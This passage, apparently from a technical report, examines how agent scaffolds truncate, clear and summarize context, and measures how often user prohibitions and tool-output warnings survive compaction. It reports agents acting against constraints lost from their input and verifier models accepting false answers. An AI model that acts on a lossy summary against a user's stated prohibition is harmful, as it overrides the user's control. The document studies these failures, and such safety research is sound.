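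Agents may also miss warnings because of how they recover answers. Suppose an agent searches the saved log for "error" and gets the line that explains the failure. Kumar's method would count this as a narrowed query, and the agent has its answer, but the search missed the notice about the backup because it returned only matching lines. The recovery rate could therefore be 77 percent for queries but much lower for warnings. Paging through the whole log would find both the explanation and the notice, but it takes more calls and tokens, and the guidance in markers tends to steer agents toward narrower searches.

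Deleted warnings are also less likely than other deleted information to appear elsewhere. In the kernel-trace experiment, the busiest process appeared in several tables, so the agent could lose any one of them and still name the process. But a program may print a warning about a backup only once. The agent in that experiment lost text from a median of 27 outputs per run and scored 15 out of 15. It would have scored the same if one of the deleted passages had contained a warning. Equal accuracy with and without truncation is therefore weak evidence that truncation is safe.

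An excerpt that shows no warning is weak evidence that the full log contains none. Suppose the scaffold keeps 20,000 characters of the 90,000-character log, and 1 log in 100 contains a serious warning at a random position. If the excerpt shows no warning, the chance that one is in the missing part is (0.01 × 70/90) / (1 − 0.01 × 20/90), or about 0.78 percent, compared with a 1 percent chance of a warning before the agent read the excerpt. If a search of the saved log would be sure to find the warning, it is worth making whenever the harm from missing the warning would be more than about 130 times as great as the effort of searching. That is almost always true for a command that wipes a backup, but not for one that prints a list of files, and an agent that searched every shortened output for warnings would waste most of its effort. The marker shows the gap in an old output, but the agent needs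 to consider that gap together with the risk of the command it is about to run.

The problem may be smaller than this suggests. The model may have learned in training that a common command is destructive, though this is less likely for a script that one company wrote for its own use. The command may prompt for confirmation and display the warning again. A careful agent may search for warnings before any step it cannot undo, whether or not it saw a marker. The extra calls that agents make after a cut could also happen to show the warning, although the scaffold truncates those outputs too.

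An experiment could settle much of this by putting an ordinary warning in the part of an output that the scaffold removes, then counting how often the agent does what the warning forbids. No arXiv preprint since June 2025 reports such an experiment, though one may have been published elsewhere. The closest evidence comes from the archive assistant that Jeffries studied, where a notice about the limits of a search was missing.

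Jeffries gave three recent models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the same tool results in two wordings. One stated the limits of the results, and the other left them out, as the real system had sometimes done. Without a notice that a search had covered only part of a document or returned only some of the matches, the agents made unsupported claims in 62 to 100 percent of answers. With the notice, the rates were 8 percent for partial searches and 0 percent for partial lists of matches. A notice that page numbers were estimates reduced the rate to 20 percent, but a notice barely helped when the agents confused two kinds of document number. The clearer wording also included some instructions on how to use the results, so the notices may not explain all of the improvement.

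A second model that checked the answers did no better. Jeffries wrote 30 false answers about partial searches, partial lists and estimated pages, and showed each to three verifier models. The verifiers accepted the false answer in all 90 trials when the tool result left out the notice, and rejected it in all 90 when the notice was there. Verifiers that received the missing facts separately still accepted 61 percent of a set of false answers when asked only whether the tool output supported them, but rejected every one when asked whether the answer was correct. A reviewer who reads the same shortened log as the agent would probably miss the same warning.

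Jeffries's results support the view that models do not notice when a notice is missing, but they do not measure how often a truncated warning leads to harm. The tool had never printed the notice, so there was no marker showing that anything was missing. The agents answered from one fixed result and could not search again, and their mistakes were false statements, not destructive commands. A direct test would use a command whose danger the model could not know from training, and would give one group of agents the full log and another the truncated log with a marker and a saved copy. A third group could get a log with the error message cut instead of the warning, which would show whether agents look for missing answers more often than for missing warnings.

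## How older turns are cleared or summarized

Unlike truncation, compaction removes text that the model has already read and may have relied on. A scaffold can clear old tool outputs, summarize the history, or use a sliding window, which drops the oldest part of the conversation. Some scaffolds combine these methods. According to Tirmazi and colleagues, Claude Code tries steps that take less compute, such as shrinking large tool outputs, before it asks a model for a summary.

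A turn here means one model call and the outputs of the tools it requested. Some documentation uses "turn" to mean a user's message and everything the agent does in reply, which can include hundreds of model calls.

### Sliding windows

A sliding window drops older turns without calling a model. When the history exceeds a set length, the scaffold sends only the most recent part of the conversation that fits, word for word. The system prompt usually stays, because the scaffold adds it separately.

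LangChain's trim_messages function can drop the oldest messages. OpenAI's Assistants API has a setting that keeps the N most recent messages and another that drops messages from the middle until the conversation fits a token budget. If N is 20 and each tool call adds two messages, one for the request and one for the output, a user's prohibition drops out of the model's input after about ten tool calls, however important it was.

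OpenClaw, a self-hosted personal assistant, counts user messages instead. codepointer's *[OpenClaw] 8 Ways to Stop Agents from Losing Context* explains that OpenClaw walks backward through the history and cuts at the start of a user message, so it never splits an exchange. A prohibition still disappears after enough later user messages, but a long run of tool calls does not push it out.

OpenAI recommends keeping only recent turns when the tasks in a conversation are independent and recent steps matter far more than earlier ones. An agent that must wait for a user's confirmation does not fit that description.

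### Clearing old tool outputs

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the open-source coding agent OpenCode clears old tool outputs. After every turn, OpenCode goes backward through the history, skipping the latest exchange and protecting about 40,000 tokens of recent tool outputs. It replaces each older output with the words "Old tool result content cleared", but only if this would free at least 20,000 tokens.

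The tool's name and arguments remain, as do the user's and model's messages. The model can still see that it printed a deployment log at turn 3 but can no longer read the log. *How does context compaction work?*, a forum explanation of the code, adds that OpenCode never clears the outputs of certain tools, such as the one that loads skills.

The 20,000-token minimum reduces cost because editing old text invalidates the cached computation for everything after it. Clearing one small output per turn could cost more than it saves.

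OpenCode's *Compaction* describes this clearing as version 1 behavior. Version 2 relies on summaries, and its settings have changed quickly. An earlier example configuration kept the most recent 8,000 tokens beside the summary, while the current default is 15,000.

Anthropic offers clearing as a service for developers who build their own agents. By default, it starts when the input passes 100,000 tokens and keeps the outputs of only the three most recent tool calls. If outputs average 1,500 tokens, it keeps 4,500 tokens, about a ninth of what OpenCode protects. Developers can raise the number of calls whose outputs are kept, or exempt particular tools. Exempting the tool that returns deployment logs would keep every warning in them, but the rest of the logs would stay in the input too. Developers can also have the service delete the arguments of the cleared calls, which removes the model's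 record of where it looked.

The developer's copy of the conversation stays complete, and each response lists how many tool uses the service cleared and how many tokens that saved. An investigator who has these numbers can tell whether clearing happened before the agent ran a harmful command.

Anthropic also lets developers clear the model's reasoning from earlier turns. If they turn this on without choosing how many turns of reasoning to keep, it keeps one. If the model noted a warning only in its reasoning, clearing that reasoning deletes the note.

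According to *Context Compaction in Claude Code*, an outside analysis, Claude Code clears outputs only from the shell, file reading and editing, file and text search, and the two web tools. Most warnings an agent meets in its environment arrive through these tools. OpenClaw works in two stages. Once the conversation fills 30 percent of the window, it cuts tool outputs of more than 4,000 characters to their first 1,500 and last 1,500. Above 50 percent, it replaces whole outputs with a placeholder. It protects the last three assistant turns from both stages. A warning in the middle of a log can therefore pass the first size limit and reach the model, then be removed many turns later because of its position in the output.

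### Summaries that replace the history

In the basic version, which Salle and colleagues call self-summarization, the scaffold adds a prompt for the model to summarize its work so far. It then starts a fresh input containing the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. The new input omits the user's original request, including any rules in it, except for what the summary restates.

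Most scaffolds wait until the context window is 90 to 95 percent full before compacting it, according to Salle and colleagues, though some start earlier. *Context & Autocompact*, an outside analysis of Claude Code's code, reports that Claude Code reserves 20,000 tokens for the summary and another 13,000 as a buffer, so a 200,000-token window triggers a summary at about 167,000. OpenCode now keeps 15 percent of the limit free, with a minimum of 16,000 tokens, so the same window would trigger a summary at 170,000. Codex has a threshold for each model, and Gemini CLI uses a share of the window that the user can configure. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for testing AI systems, uses a 90 percent threshold by default, according to the institute's *Compaction*. These thresholds depend on token counts, regardless of the state of the task, so a summary can happen between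 a user's "wait for my confirmation" and the confirmation.

The instructions given to the summarizer differ more than the triggers do. Codex's prompt calls for a handoff summary for another model that will resume the task. According to *Codex CLI Context Management Research*, the summary should cover progress and decisions, constraints and user preferences, remaining work, and critical data. OpenCode's prompt specifies the objective and requirements, decisions, completed and active work, blockers, next moves, and relevant files. Gemini CLI's prompt calls for a structured snapshot in XML, a format with labeled fields. Claude Code also writes a structured summary, and it merges any instructions the user supplies with its own prompt.

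Anthropic has two default summarization prompts for developers. The one in its software development kit has five headings, and the first covers the user's request together with "any clarifications or constraints they specified". The default for server-side compaction is a single paragraph that calls for anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", and doesn't mention constraints. According to Anthropic's *Compaction*, a developer's own instructions replace this prompt entirely. Its example instructions focus the summary on code snippets, variable names and technical decisions, so a developer who copied them would have a prompt that doesn't mention the user's constraints.

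Codex's summarization prompt and Anthropic's two contain no instruction to include warnings found in the environment. The closest items are Codex's "critical data" and, in the software kit's prompt, technical constraints the agent has uncovered. A summarizer may include a warning under either item, but only if it treats the warning as relevant.

If the history is too long for the summary request, OpenCode sends the summarizer a shortened text version that may leave out the oldest exchanges, including the user's first instructions. Later summaries build on the resulting summary, so they cannot restore those instructions.

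### Compaction services from Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers who build their own scaffold can leave summarization to the model's provider. In Anthropic's threshold version, the server writes a summary once the input passes a set size (150,000 tokens by default, 50,000 at minimum). The summary goes into a special block in the conversation, and on later requests the server ignores every message before that block. Developers can have the server pause after the summary so they can add recent messages or instructions back before the model continues.

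Anthropic's *Compaction overview* now recommends a newer version in which the developer requests the summary. The developer's program can request it while the agent keeps working. It can also keep recent turns word for word, so the summary covers only older ones. Both versions are in beta. The software kit's older method replaces the entire message history, and in Anthropic's illustration it reduces a conversation of nearly 100,000 tokens to 2,000 or 3,000. Anthropic advises against this method for tasks that need precise recall of early details.

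OpenAI also offers compaction, either when the input reaches a threshold or through a separate request. Either way, the server returns an encrypted item that carries forward the earlier state, sometimes along with items kept from the old input. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes the encrypted item as opaque and not meant for people to interpret, so a user cannot read it to check whether it contains a prohibition.

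According to *Codex CLI Context Compaction* (2026), Codex compacts context in one of two ways. With OpenAI's own models, it calls the compaction service and stores the encrypted item. With other providers, it has the model write a plain-text summary that the user can read. Tirmazi and colleagues, who examined version 0.125.0, instead describe one mechanism for every model. Whichever method a version uses, Codex shows users a message that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

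On the plain-text route, Codex stores the summary as a user message. Codex ranks users' messages above the model's own, so a constraint that the summary restates keeps its rank, even if the summary restates it incorrectly.

### What each scaffold keeps word for word

The scaffolds differ most in how they treat the user's own messages. The change that first added compaction to Codex, *feat: context compaction (#3446)*, built the new input from every previous user message plus the summary. In more recent descriptions of the plain-text route, user messages still stay, but one description gives a figure of 20,000 recent tokens. These descriptions are consistent if Codex keeps the newest user messages up to that limit, which would cover everything a user types in most sessions. When Codex compacts in the middle of its work, it also puts the tool definitions and information about the environment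 back before the last user message, according to *OpenAI Codex 上下文压缩源码剖析*, an analysis of its source code.

After compaction, Claude Code reloads the main project file and most other startup content. It also immediately rereads up to five files, so a warning in one of them may return. Users can also manually compact only part of the history.

| Scaffold | Word for word after a summary | Only in the summary, if anywhere |
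|---|---|---|
| Codex, plain-text route | Initial context, user messages up to a limit | Tool outputs, the model's messages |
| Claude Code | System prompt, main project file and most other startup content, up to five files | What the user typed, tool outputs, rules for particular folders until the agent opens a matching file |
| OpenCode 2, own summary | System prompt, current instruction files, about 15,000 recent tokens with long tool outputs shortened | Everything older, including the user's request |
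| OpenCode 2, provider's compaction | Instruction files, recent user messages up to 15,000 tokens | Other messages and tool outputs, in encrypted form |
| Anthropic's threshold service | System prompt, plus anything the developer adds back | All earlier messages |

A prohibition typed into the conversation therefore has a good chance of staying whole in Codex. In Claude Code and in OpenCode's default setup, whether an older prohibition survives depends on the summarizer. After a summary, OpenCode reloads its instruction files and Claude Code reloads the main project file, so a prohibition written in those files comes back.

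### A session of 90 turns

The following session is invented, but its settings are borrowed from OpenCode. Clearing works as in version 1, except that the latest exchange isn't protected, and summaries work as in version 2. The window is 200,000 tokens, and the system prompt, tool descriptions and instruction files take 26,000 of them. The model writes 1,000 tokens every turn. For the first 40 turns the agent reads logs and files, and each tool output is 1,500 tokens. After that it mostly makes edits and runs short tests, with tool outputs of 300 tokens.

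At turn 3 the agent prints part of a deployment log, and this time the scaffold includes the line warning that the reset command also wipes the backup. At turn 10 the user writes, "Don't reset anything until I confirm." The model's input contains both in full, along with everything else, and grows by 2,500 tokens a turn.

At turn 39, 13 outputs totaling 19,500 tokens are outside the protected 40,000 tokens, which is not enough for clearing to run. At turn 40, there are 14 such outputs totaling 21,000 tokens, so clearing runs. It replaces the outputs of turns 1 to 14 with placeholders, reducing the input from 126,000 tokens to 105,000. This removes the warning but leaves the user's prohibition in place. If the model wrote at turn 3 that a reset would wipe the backup, that sentence also remains, because it is in the model's own message. If the model wrote only that it had found the failed step,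 just a placeholder remains where the warning was.

The outputs of the next 50 turns are short, so they never add up to another 20,000 tokens that clearing could remove. At turn 90 the input reaches 170,000 tokens and the scaffold writes a summary of, say, 3,000 tokens. The new input is 44,000 tokens long and consists of 26,000 tokens of fixed text, the summary, and 15,000 tokens of recent conversation, which go back to about turn 80.

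| Point in the session | Input size in tokens | Warning from turn 3 | Prohibition from turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After turn 10 | 51,000 | In full | In full |
| After clearing at turn 40 | 105,000 | Placeholder, plus any comment the model wrote | In full |
| After the summary at turn 90 | 44,000 | Only if the model commented on it and the summary repeats the comment | Only if the summary restates it |

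At turn 90, the summarizer's input still contained the prohibition, so the summary could have included it. But clearing had removed the warning 50 turns earlier, when it replaced the log, so even a perfect summarizer could only have passed on the model's comment.

Codex's plain-text route would have kept the prohibition as the user typed it. A 30-turn sliding window would have dropped the warning from the input after turn 33 and the prohibition after turn 40, with no summary to restate either.

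### Clearing compared with summarizing

Clearing old tool outputs costs less than summarizing older turns and, in the best-known comparison, works about as well. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) ran SWE-agent with five model configurations on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. Tool outputs made up about 84 percent of the tokens in an average turn, so deleting them saves a lot.

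The study compared three ways of handling an agent's history. The first let the history grow. The second, clearing, which the study calls observation masking, replaced every tool output older than the last ten turns with a placeholder and kept all the model's reasoning and actions. The third waited until 31 turns had built up, then condensed the oldest 21 into a running summary and kept the last ten whole.

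| Model | Solved: full history | Solved: clearing | Solved: summary | Cost per task: full history | Clearing | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% | $1.12 | $0.55 | $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning at length | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% | $0.51 | $0.46 | $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% | $1.29 | $0.61 | $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% | $0.41 | $0.18 | $0.24 |
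| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning at length | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% | $0.56 | $0.24 | $0.25 |

Clearing was cheapest in four of the five configurations. Its solve rate was within about a point of summarizing's in four configurations and five points higher in the last. Most of these differences are smaller than the uncertainty of three or four points on each figure. In the last configuration, the agent solved significantly fewer tasks with either method than with the full history, by the paper's own test. This is an exception to the paper's conclusion that shortening does not significantly reduce performance.

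Writing the summaries accounted for part of their extra cost, up to 7.2 percent of the total cost. The rest came from longer runs. Agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with clearing. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise have led the agent to stop, but they did not test this directly.

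A window size that works in one scaffold may not work in another. In a smaller test of 50 tasks with OpenHands, clearing did badly with the ten-turn window and matched summaries only when the window was enlarged to 58 turns. The paper suggests this is because OpenHands keeps failed attempts in the history, while SWE-agent removes some of them, so ten turns in OpenHands contain less useful text.

Later work with stronger models suggests the same. Salle and colleagues compared OpenCode's summaries alone with its summaries plus clearing. Every model they tried scored about the same both ways on PaperBench, a test of reproducing research papers. They used only three papers, with two runs for each configuration.

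These results don't show that clearing is safe for cautions. As Salle and colleagues point out, both of Lindenbauer's treatments kept the system prompt and the user's task prompt word for word, so neither could lose a rule stated there. The tasks also didn't include a user adding a prohibition later, such as at turn 10. Both treatments could lose warnings in tool outputs, but, as with truncation, an unchanged solve rate is weak evidence that they did no harm. The summarizer reads the old output before the scaffold drops it, which gives the summary treatment an advantage for such warnings that the figures don't measure.

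Lindenbauer and colleagues also tested a combination that keeps this advantage. It clears outputs once they are more than ten turns old and writes a summary only after many more turns, but it gives the summarizer the original outputs instead of the placeholders. With Qwen3-Coder 480B on 50 tasks, it cost 7 percent less than clearing alone and 11 percent less than summaries alone. In the invented session, the summarizer's input at turn 90 would have included the warning from turn 3.

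## How often constraints survive compaction

The comparison between clearing and summarizing does not show whether constraints survive, because both methods kept the user's task prompt word for word. Other researchers have since searched the shortened text for the user's constraints. Retention averaged 17 percent in one study and was 81 percent in another. The two studies used different histories, summarizers and definitions of a constraint.

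### Constraints planted in long histories

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CONPACT, a test suite with 15 constraints that a user might attach to a task, such as drafting emails but never sending them, not opening files in a confidential folder, or using metric units. Some concern only style, such as ending every reply with a fixed sentence.

Each constraint was added to the first user message of 50 long histories in each of three scenarios, giving 750 cases per scenario for each compaction method. The chat histories join an average of 128 real ChatGPT conversations, matched by topic, and contain about 257 user messages each. The tool-use histories join about seven sessions of an agent that runs commands and calls tools. The research histories are single sessions in which an agent searches the web at length to answer one question. Each history is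 about 100,000 tokens long. GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model with a larger context window, instead received histories of 220,000 tokens and at most 300 cases per scenario.

After compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether the shortened text still contained the constraint as an instruction. Paraphrases counted, but text that was only vaguely similar in theme did not. A person who labeled 50 of the shortened texts without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts agreed with it on all 50.

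The table gives retention as a percentage. The "paragraph prompt" is Anthropic's one-paragraph default for server-side compaction, which does not mention constraints. The "Pi prompt", which OpenClaw uses, has a heading for constraints and preferences. The last column comes from a separate test on constraints that people wrote in real GitHub issues.

| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat | GitHub issues |
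|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last five turns only | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 17.5 |
| LLMLingua-2 (deletes tokens) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, paragraph prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, paragraph prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 22.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, paragraph prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 | 21.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, paragraph prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 | not tested |
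| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 | not tested |

The 17 percent average matches the plain mean of the 24 figures in the first three columns, so it combines several methods and doesn't describe any one scaffold. Two of the eight methods had almost no chance of keeping the constraint. A five-turn window drops the first message by design, and LLMLingua-2, a small model that deletes the tokens it rates as less important, had to cut each history to 500 tokens. The four setups that used an open-weight model to write a summary kept the constraint about 9 percent of the time on average, and GPT-5.4-mini kept it about 50 percent of the time.

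Even the best summarizer's results varied widely with the type of history. With the Pi prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98 percent of constraints in the research histories but 6.7 percent in the chats. The constraint is easy to find in a research history, which has only one or two user messages. In a chat history, it is one sentence among hundreds of requests on many subjects, which probably explains much of the difference.

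Wang and colleagues also tested whether a model still obeyed the constraint. They added a request that invited a violation, such as "Email Sarah and let her know I'll be late", and offered two responses, one that respected the constraint and one that broke it. gpt-oss-120b made the choice. With no constraint in its input, it picked the compliant response 46 to 51 percent of the time. With the constraint placed after the summary, it did so in at least 93 percent of cases. Effective retention locates the result after compaction on the scale between these two points:

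effective retention = (compliance after compaction − compliance with no constraint) / (compliance with the constraint restated − compliance with no constraint)

For gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt on tool-use histories, the estimated survival rate is (60.7 − 46.1) / (98.4 − 46.1), or about 28 percent. The judge found the constraint in 36 percent of the same summaries. When the model read the whole history without compaction, it complied in only 59 to 71 percent of cases, so compaction does not cause all the failures.

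For six of the constraints, the team let the model write its own reply or tool call, because a test with two fixed answers might miss how an agent behaves when it isn't limited to those answers. The model complied in 31.8 percent of cases after compaction, barely more than the 27.8 percent with no constraint, and in 99.7 percent when the constraint came after the summary.

### Length, position and wording

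Summarizers lose fewer constraints from shorter histories. On tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90 percent, and it fell as the histories grew to 100,000. The summaries hardly grew. gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt wrote 533 tokens on average for a 10,000-token history and 631 for a 100,000-token one, so it had to summarize ten times as much text in nearly the same space. A scaffold that compacts earlier should lose fewer constraints each time, but it will compact more often, and Wang and colleagues did not measure the net effect over a whole session.

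Constraints stated late in a history survive compaction more often than those stated early. In 100,000-token tool-use histories, the same summarizer kept a constraint 36 percent of the time when it was in the first user message, 57 percent when it was in the middle, and 80 percent when it was in the last message before compaction. Halving the history raised the first two figures to 59 and 70 percent and left the third almost unchanged, at 81. Retention therefore seems to depend more on how far the constraint is from the end of the history, where the scaffold inserts the summary request, than on its place in the order of events. Users tend to state their rules at the start, where retention is lowest.

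Firmer wording helps a little. The three variants tested put "This is an important constraint:", "For the rest of this session", or both before the plain sentence. On tool-use histories, the plain sentence survived in 9.1 percent of summaries by gpt-oss-120b with the paragraph prompt. Marking it as important raised this to 22.0 percent, naming the session to 18.5, and doing both to 24.1. With the Pi prompt, all three variants survived in 36 to 38 percent of summaries, compared with 24.4 for the plain sentence. Even with the firmer wording, these summarizers dropped the constraint most of the time.

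Repeating the constraint also helps. In chat histories, retention rose quickly as the number of copies went from one to ten and leveled off at around 30, far more copies than anyone would normally include.

The type of constraint affects survival less than the summarizer does. Preferences between equally good options, such as metric over imperial units, survived most often on average, reaching 36 percent with gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt. Instructions about process, such as always searching the web before answering, survived least often. The order varied between scenarios, and in several of them limits on the agent's actions survived as rarely as process instructions. Even the best open-weight setup lost nearly two thirds or more of the constraints of each type.

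### Constraints from real work

A planted constraint is added to a history that was recorded without it, so the agent in that history carries on as if nobody had stated the rule. A summarizer may reasonably treat such a rule as unimportant. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues collected 126 constraints from GitHub issues that coding agents had worked on, in sessions of 90,000 to 110,000 tokens. One issue told the agent to ignore runtime errors about tracing information that it could not send. The agents had these constraints in their input from the start, and some repeated them while working.

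Most methods kept more of these constraints than of the planted ones, but none kept more than 28.6 percent. Even the five-turn window kept 17.5 percent, because an agent had sometimes restated the constraint near the end. This test did not include GPT-5.4-mini, so that maximum applies to open-weight summarizers.

Salle and colleagues sampled 44 sessions with at least one compaction from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions between people and Claude Code. They had Claude Sonnet 5 extract the explicit constraints that the user had given before the compaction and that still applied, 269 in total. A judge then read only the next summary and decided whether an agent continuing from it would still know each constraint. The summaries preserved 81 percent of them.

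Loss rates differed greatly by category. Feature specifications, which describe what to build, made up 36 percent of the constraints, and the summaries lost 6.2 percent of them. The summaries lost 35.9 percent of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8 percent of limits on scope, such as "don't touch X". There were only 39 process instructions, so their true loss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 to 52 percent. Still, the gap between these two categories and feature specifications is much too large to be due to chance. With GPT-5.6 Sol as a second judge, the overall loss rate was higher, at 24.5 percent, and the order of process instructions and limits on scope was reversed, but both were still lost far more often than feature specifications.

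An order to wait for confirmation belongs to one of the two fragile categories, so a retention rate of about 64 percent is a better guide to whether it will survive than the headline 81 percent.

The same team measured constraint loss on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent rebuilds an existing program from scratch. Under the task prompt's rules against cheating, the agent may not copy the original program into its submission or use the internet, and must write an original implementation. These rules are in the first user message, so after OpenCode, the scaffold used here, compacts the context, they remain only where the summary restates them. The summarization prompt included an explicit instruction to provide constraints that should persist.

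| Model | Rules lost per summary, of 3 | Share of rules kept | Summaries missing at least one rule | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 83% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 41% | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 9% | 99% | 80% |

The table somewhat exaggerates how much the models differ in writing a single summary, because the averages include late summaries in long runs and the GPT models compacted more often than Claude Opus 4.6. But the difference exists from the start, as the first summaries by both GPT models already lacked more than one rule on average. The judge probably understated the losses. When a person labeled 110 of the summaries, 16 of the 21 disagreements were over rules that the judge had marked as kept and the person had marked as lost.

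### Why 17 and 81 percent can both be right

The most obvious difference between the two studies, stitching, explains only part of the gap. CONPACT's chat histories are stitched together from separate conversations, so a summarizer may treat a rule from the first as no longer in force by the last. But the research and GitHub histories are single sessions, and most constraints were lost there too. Open-weight models kept between 1 and 20 percent of the constraints in the research histories, and retention in the GitHub sessions stayed below 29 percent.

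The summarizers probably account for more of the difference. Wang and colleagues tested mostly small or mid-sized open-weight models, and replacing these with GPT-5.4-mini raised the average survival rate from about 9 to about 50 percent, even though its histories were twice as long. The SWE-chat summaries came from Claude Code. In a different scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 83 percent of the ProgramBench rules, close to the 81 percent from real sessions, which suggests that the choice of model matters more than the scaffold's prompt. Claude Code also has more room for its summary. The open-weight summaries of 100,000-token histories ran to between 350 and 860 tokens, while Claude Code reserves 20,000. Claude Code rarely needs that many, but the extra room reduces the pressure to leave out a one-line rule.

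Constraints in real sessions are also better placed to survive. By default, CONPACT puts the constraint in the first message, the worst position for every summarizer affected by position. Users in real sessions add constraints as the work goes on, so some will be close to the compaction.

The two studies also counted different things. Salle and colleagues included feature specifications, which CONPACT's definition of a planted constraint excludes. Without feature specifications, their survival rate falls from 81 percent to about 74 percent (45 of 173 constraints lost). Their judge accepted a constraint that the summary "clearly implies", while CONPACT's judge required a stated instruction. Stricter judging lowers the survival rate, but using the second judge changed it by less than six points, so judging cannot explain most of the 64-point gap.

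Nobody has run the same histories through both sets of summarizers, which would show how much each difference contributes. Until someone does, the better estimate is 81 percent for a coding session in Claude Code with a single compaction, and well below half for an agent whose scaffold assigns summaries to a small model. Both studies left out warnings in tool outputs.

### Constraints that survive with a different meaning

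A summary can keep a constraint, drop it, or change its meaning. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, examined 270 runs of an agent that completes errands across simulated apps. GPT-5.6 Luna served as both agent and summarizer, with OpenClaw's summarization prompt. They traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the action carried out a specific entry in a summary, and in 15 of those the entry had restated the task with a different meaning.

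In one case, the user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". Those words limited which titles to send, but the summary left them out and listed a to-do item to send the friend the list of movies. The agent sent every title in the user's note, including ones the friend had not asked for. The original request was still in the agent's input, because the scaffold in this experiment never compacts it, but the agent followed the summary.

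The 35 failures come from only ten scenarios, so the share of 15 is imprecise. Salle and colleagues found that only 3 of their 269 constraints were contradicted outright. A softened or narrowed constraint is harder to detect than a contradicted one, and a judge that accepts paraphrases could count it as kept.

### Repeated compaction

A long session compacts many times, and each summary is based on the one before. On ProgramBench, Salle and colleagues counted how many of the three rules were missing at each compaction. The last column below shows what would remain if every summary lost about 31 percent of the surviving rules, as the first one did.

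| Summary in the run | Rules missing, of 3 | Share of rules left | Share left at a constant loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 69% | 69% |
| 10th | 1.93 | 36% | 3% |
| 15th | 2.41 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 30th | 2.65 | 12% | less than 0.01% |

Rules disappear much more slowly than they would if every summary removed the same share as the first. The first summary removed 31 percent, and the next nine together removed about half of what was left, or roughly 7 percent each.

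Large differences between runs could produce this pattern. Suppose that in half the runs each summary has a 60 percent chance of losing any given rule, and in the other half a 2 percent chance. On average, the first summary would lose 31 percent of the rules, but 41 percent would remain after the tenth, nearly all of them in the runs with the 2 percent chance. Loss averaged over all runs would appear to slow even though the chance of losing a rule stayed constant within each run.

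The three models do differ this much, but that alone cannot explain the figure, because the careful model, Claude Opus 4.6, rarely reached a tenth summary. Salle and colleagues varied the context size that triggers compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 4.9 compactions per run across the three benchmarks, GPT-5.4 averaged 15.1 and GPT-5.3-Codex 27.7. At 260,000 tokens and above, all three averaged fewer than five. The tenth summaries therefore come mostly from the two GPT models at the lowest settings. Both lost more than a third of the rules in the first summary, and losing rules at that rate in every summary would leave them with even less than 3 percent by the tenth.

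Rule loss must slow within the GPT runs. GPT-5.4 lost more than one rule in its first summary, and its average over all summaries was not much higher, at 1.76 rules missing. This suggests that a rule that makes it into the first summary, perhaps under a heading for instructions, tends to pass into the next one almost unchanged. The summarizer then copies a short list that is already in the right form, whereas the first time it had to pick the rule out of a long history. Differences between runs of the same model would produce the same averages, and only following individual rules through individual runs could tell the two explanations apart.

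Part of the rise from 0.92 to 1.93 also comes from the changing mix of runs. Runs by Claude Opus 4.6 lower the average at the first summary and mostly drop out later, so the average number of missing rules would rise even if no run lost any after its first compaction. The table therefore overstates how many rules a given run loses between the first and tenth summaries.

A smaller experiment found the opposite pattern, with little loss at first and more later. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, put 20 unusual project decisions, such as a retry limit of seven instead of the default three, in a simulated 88-turn conversation. They then summarized the conversation, added more work, and summarized the result again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 retained 91 percent of the decisions after one round, 62 percent after two and 46 percent after three, averaged over five repetitions. The agent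 kept working and gave no sign that it had lost any of them.

The high first figure agrees with CONPACT's result for short histories, since the conversation was only 23,000 characters long, or about 6,000 tokens. The lengths chosen for the summaries probably explain much of the later drop. By the third round the total compression was 31-fold, which would leave a summary of about 740 characters if measured against the original conversation. Twenty decisions of 45 characters each would need 900, so no summarizer could have kept them all in full. The 46 percent therefore indicates what happens under extreme compression, not what would happen in a scaffold that allows summaries of thousands of tokens.

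Zahn and Chana also compressed 2,000 facts about drug compounds, 111,000 characters in all, into a summary of about 3,000 characters, and then asked about 20 facts chosen at random. The model answered 40 percent correctly and said it no longer had the information for the rest. The 40 percent is hard to reconcile with the summary's length. Each fact took about 55 characters, so the summary had room for roughly 54 full facts, and keeping 40 percent of the 2,000 would leave fewer than four characters for each. The 20 questions may have happened to cover facts the summary kept, or the summary may have been longer than reported. The absence of wrong answers is more useful, because it shows that a model asked directly about a missing fact can say that it is missing. But nobody asks an agent about a forgotten prohibition before it acts.

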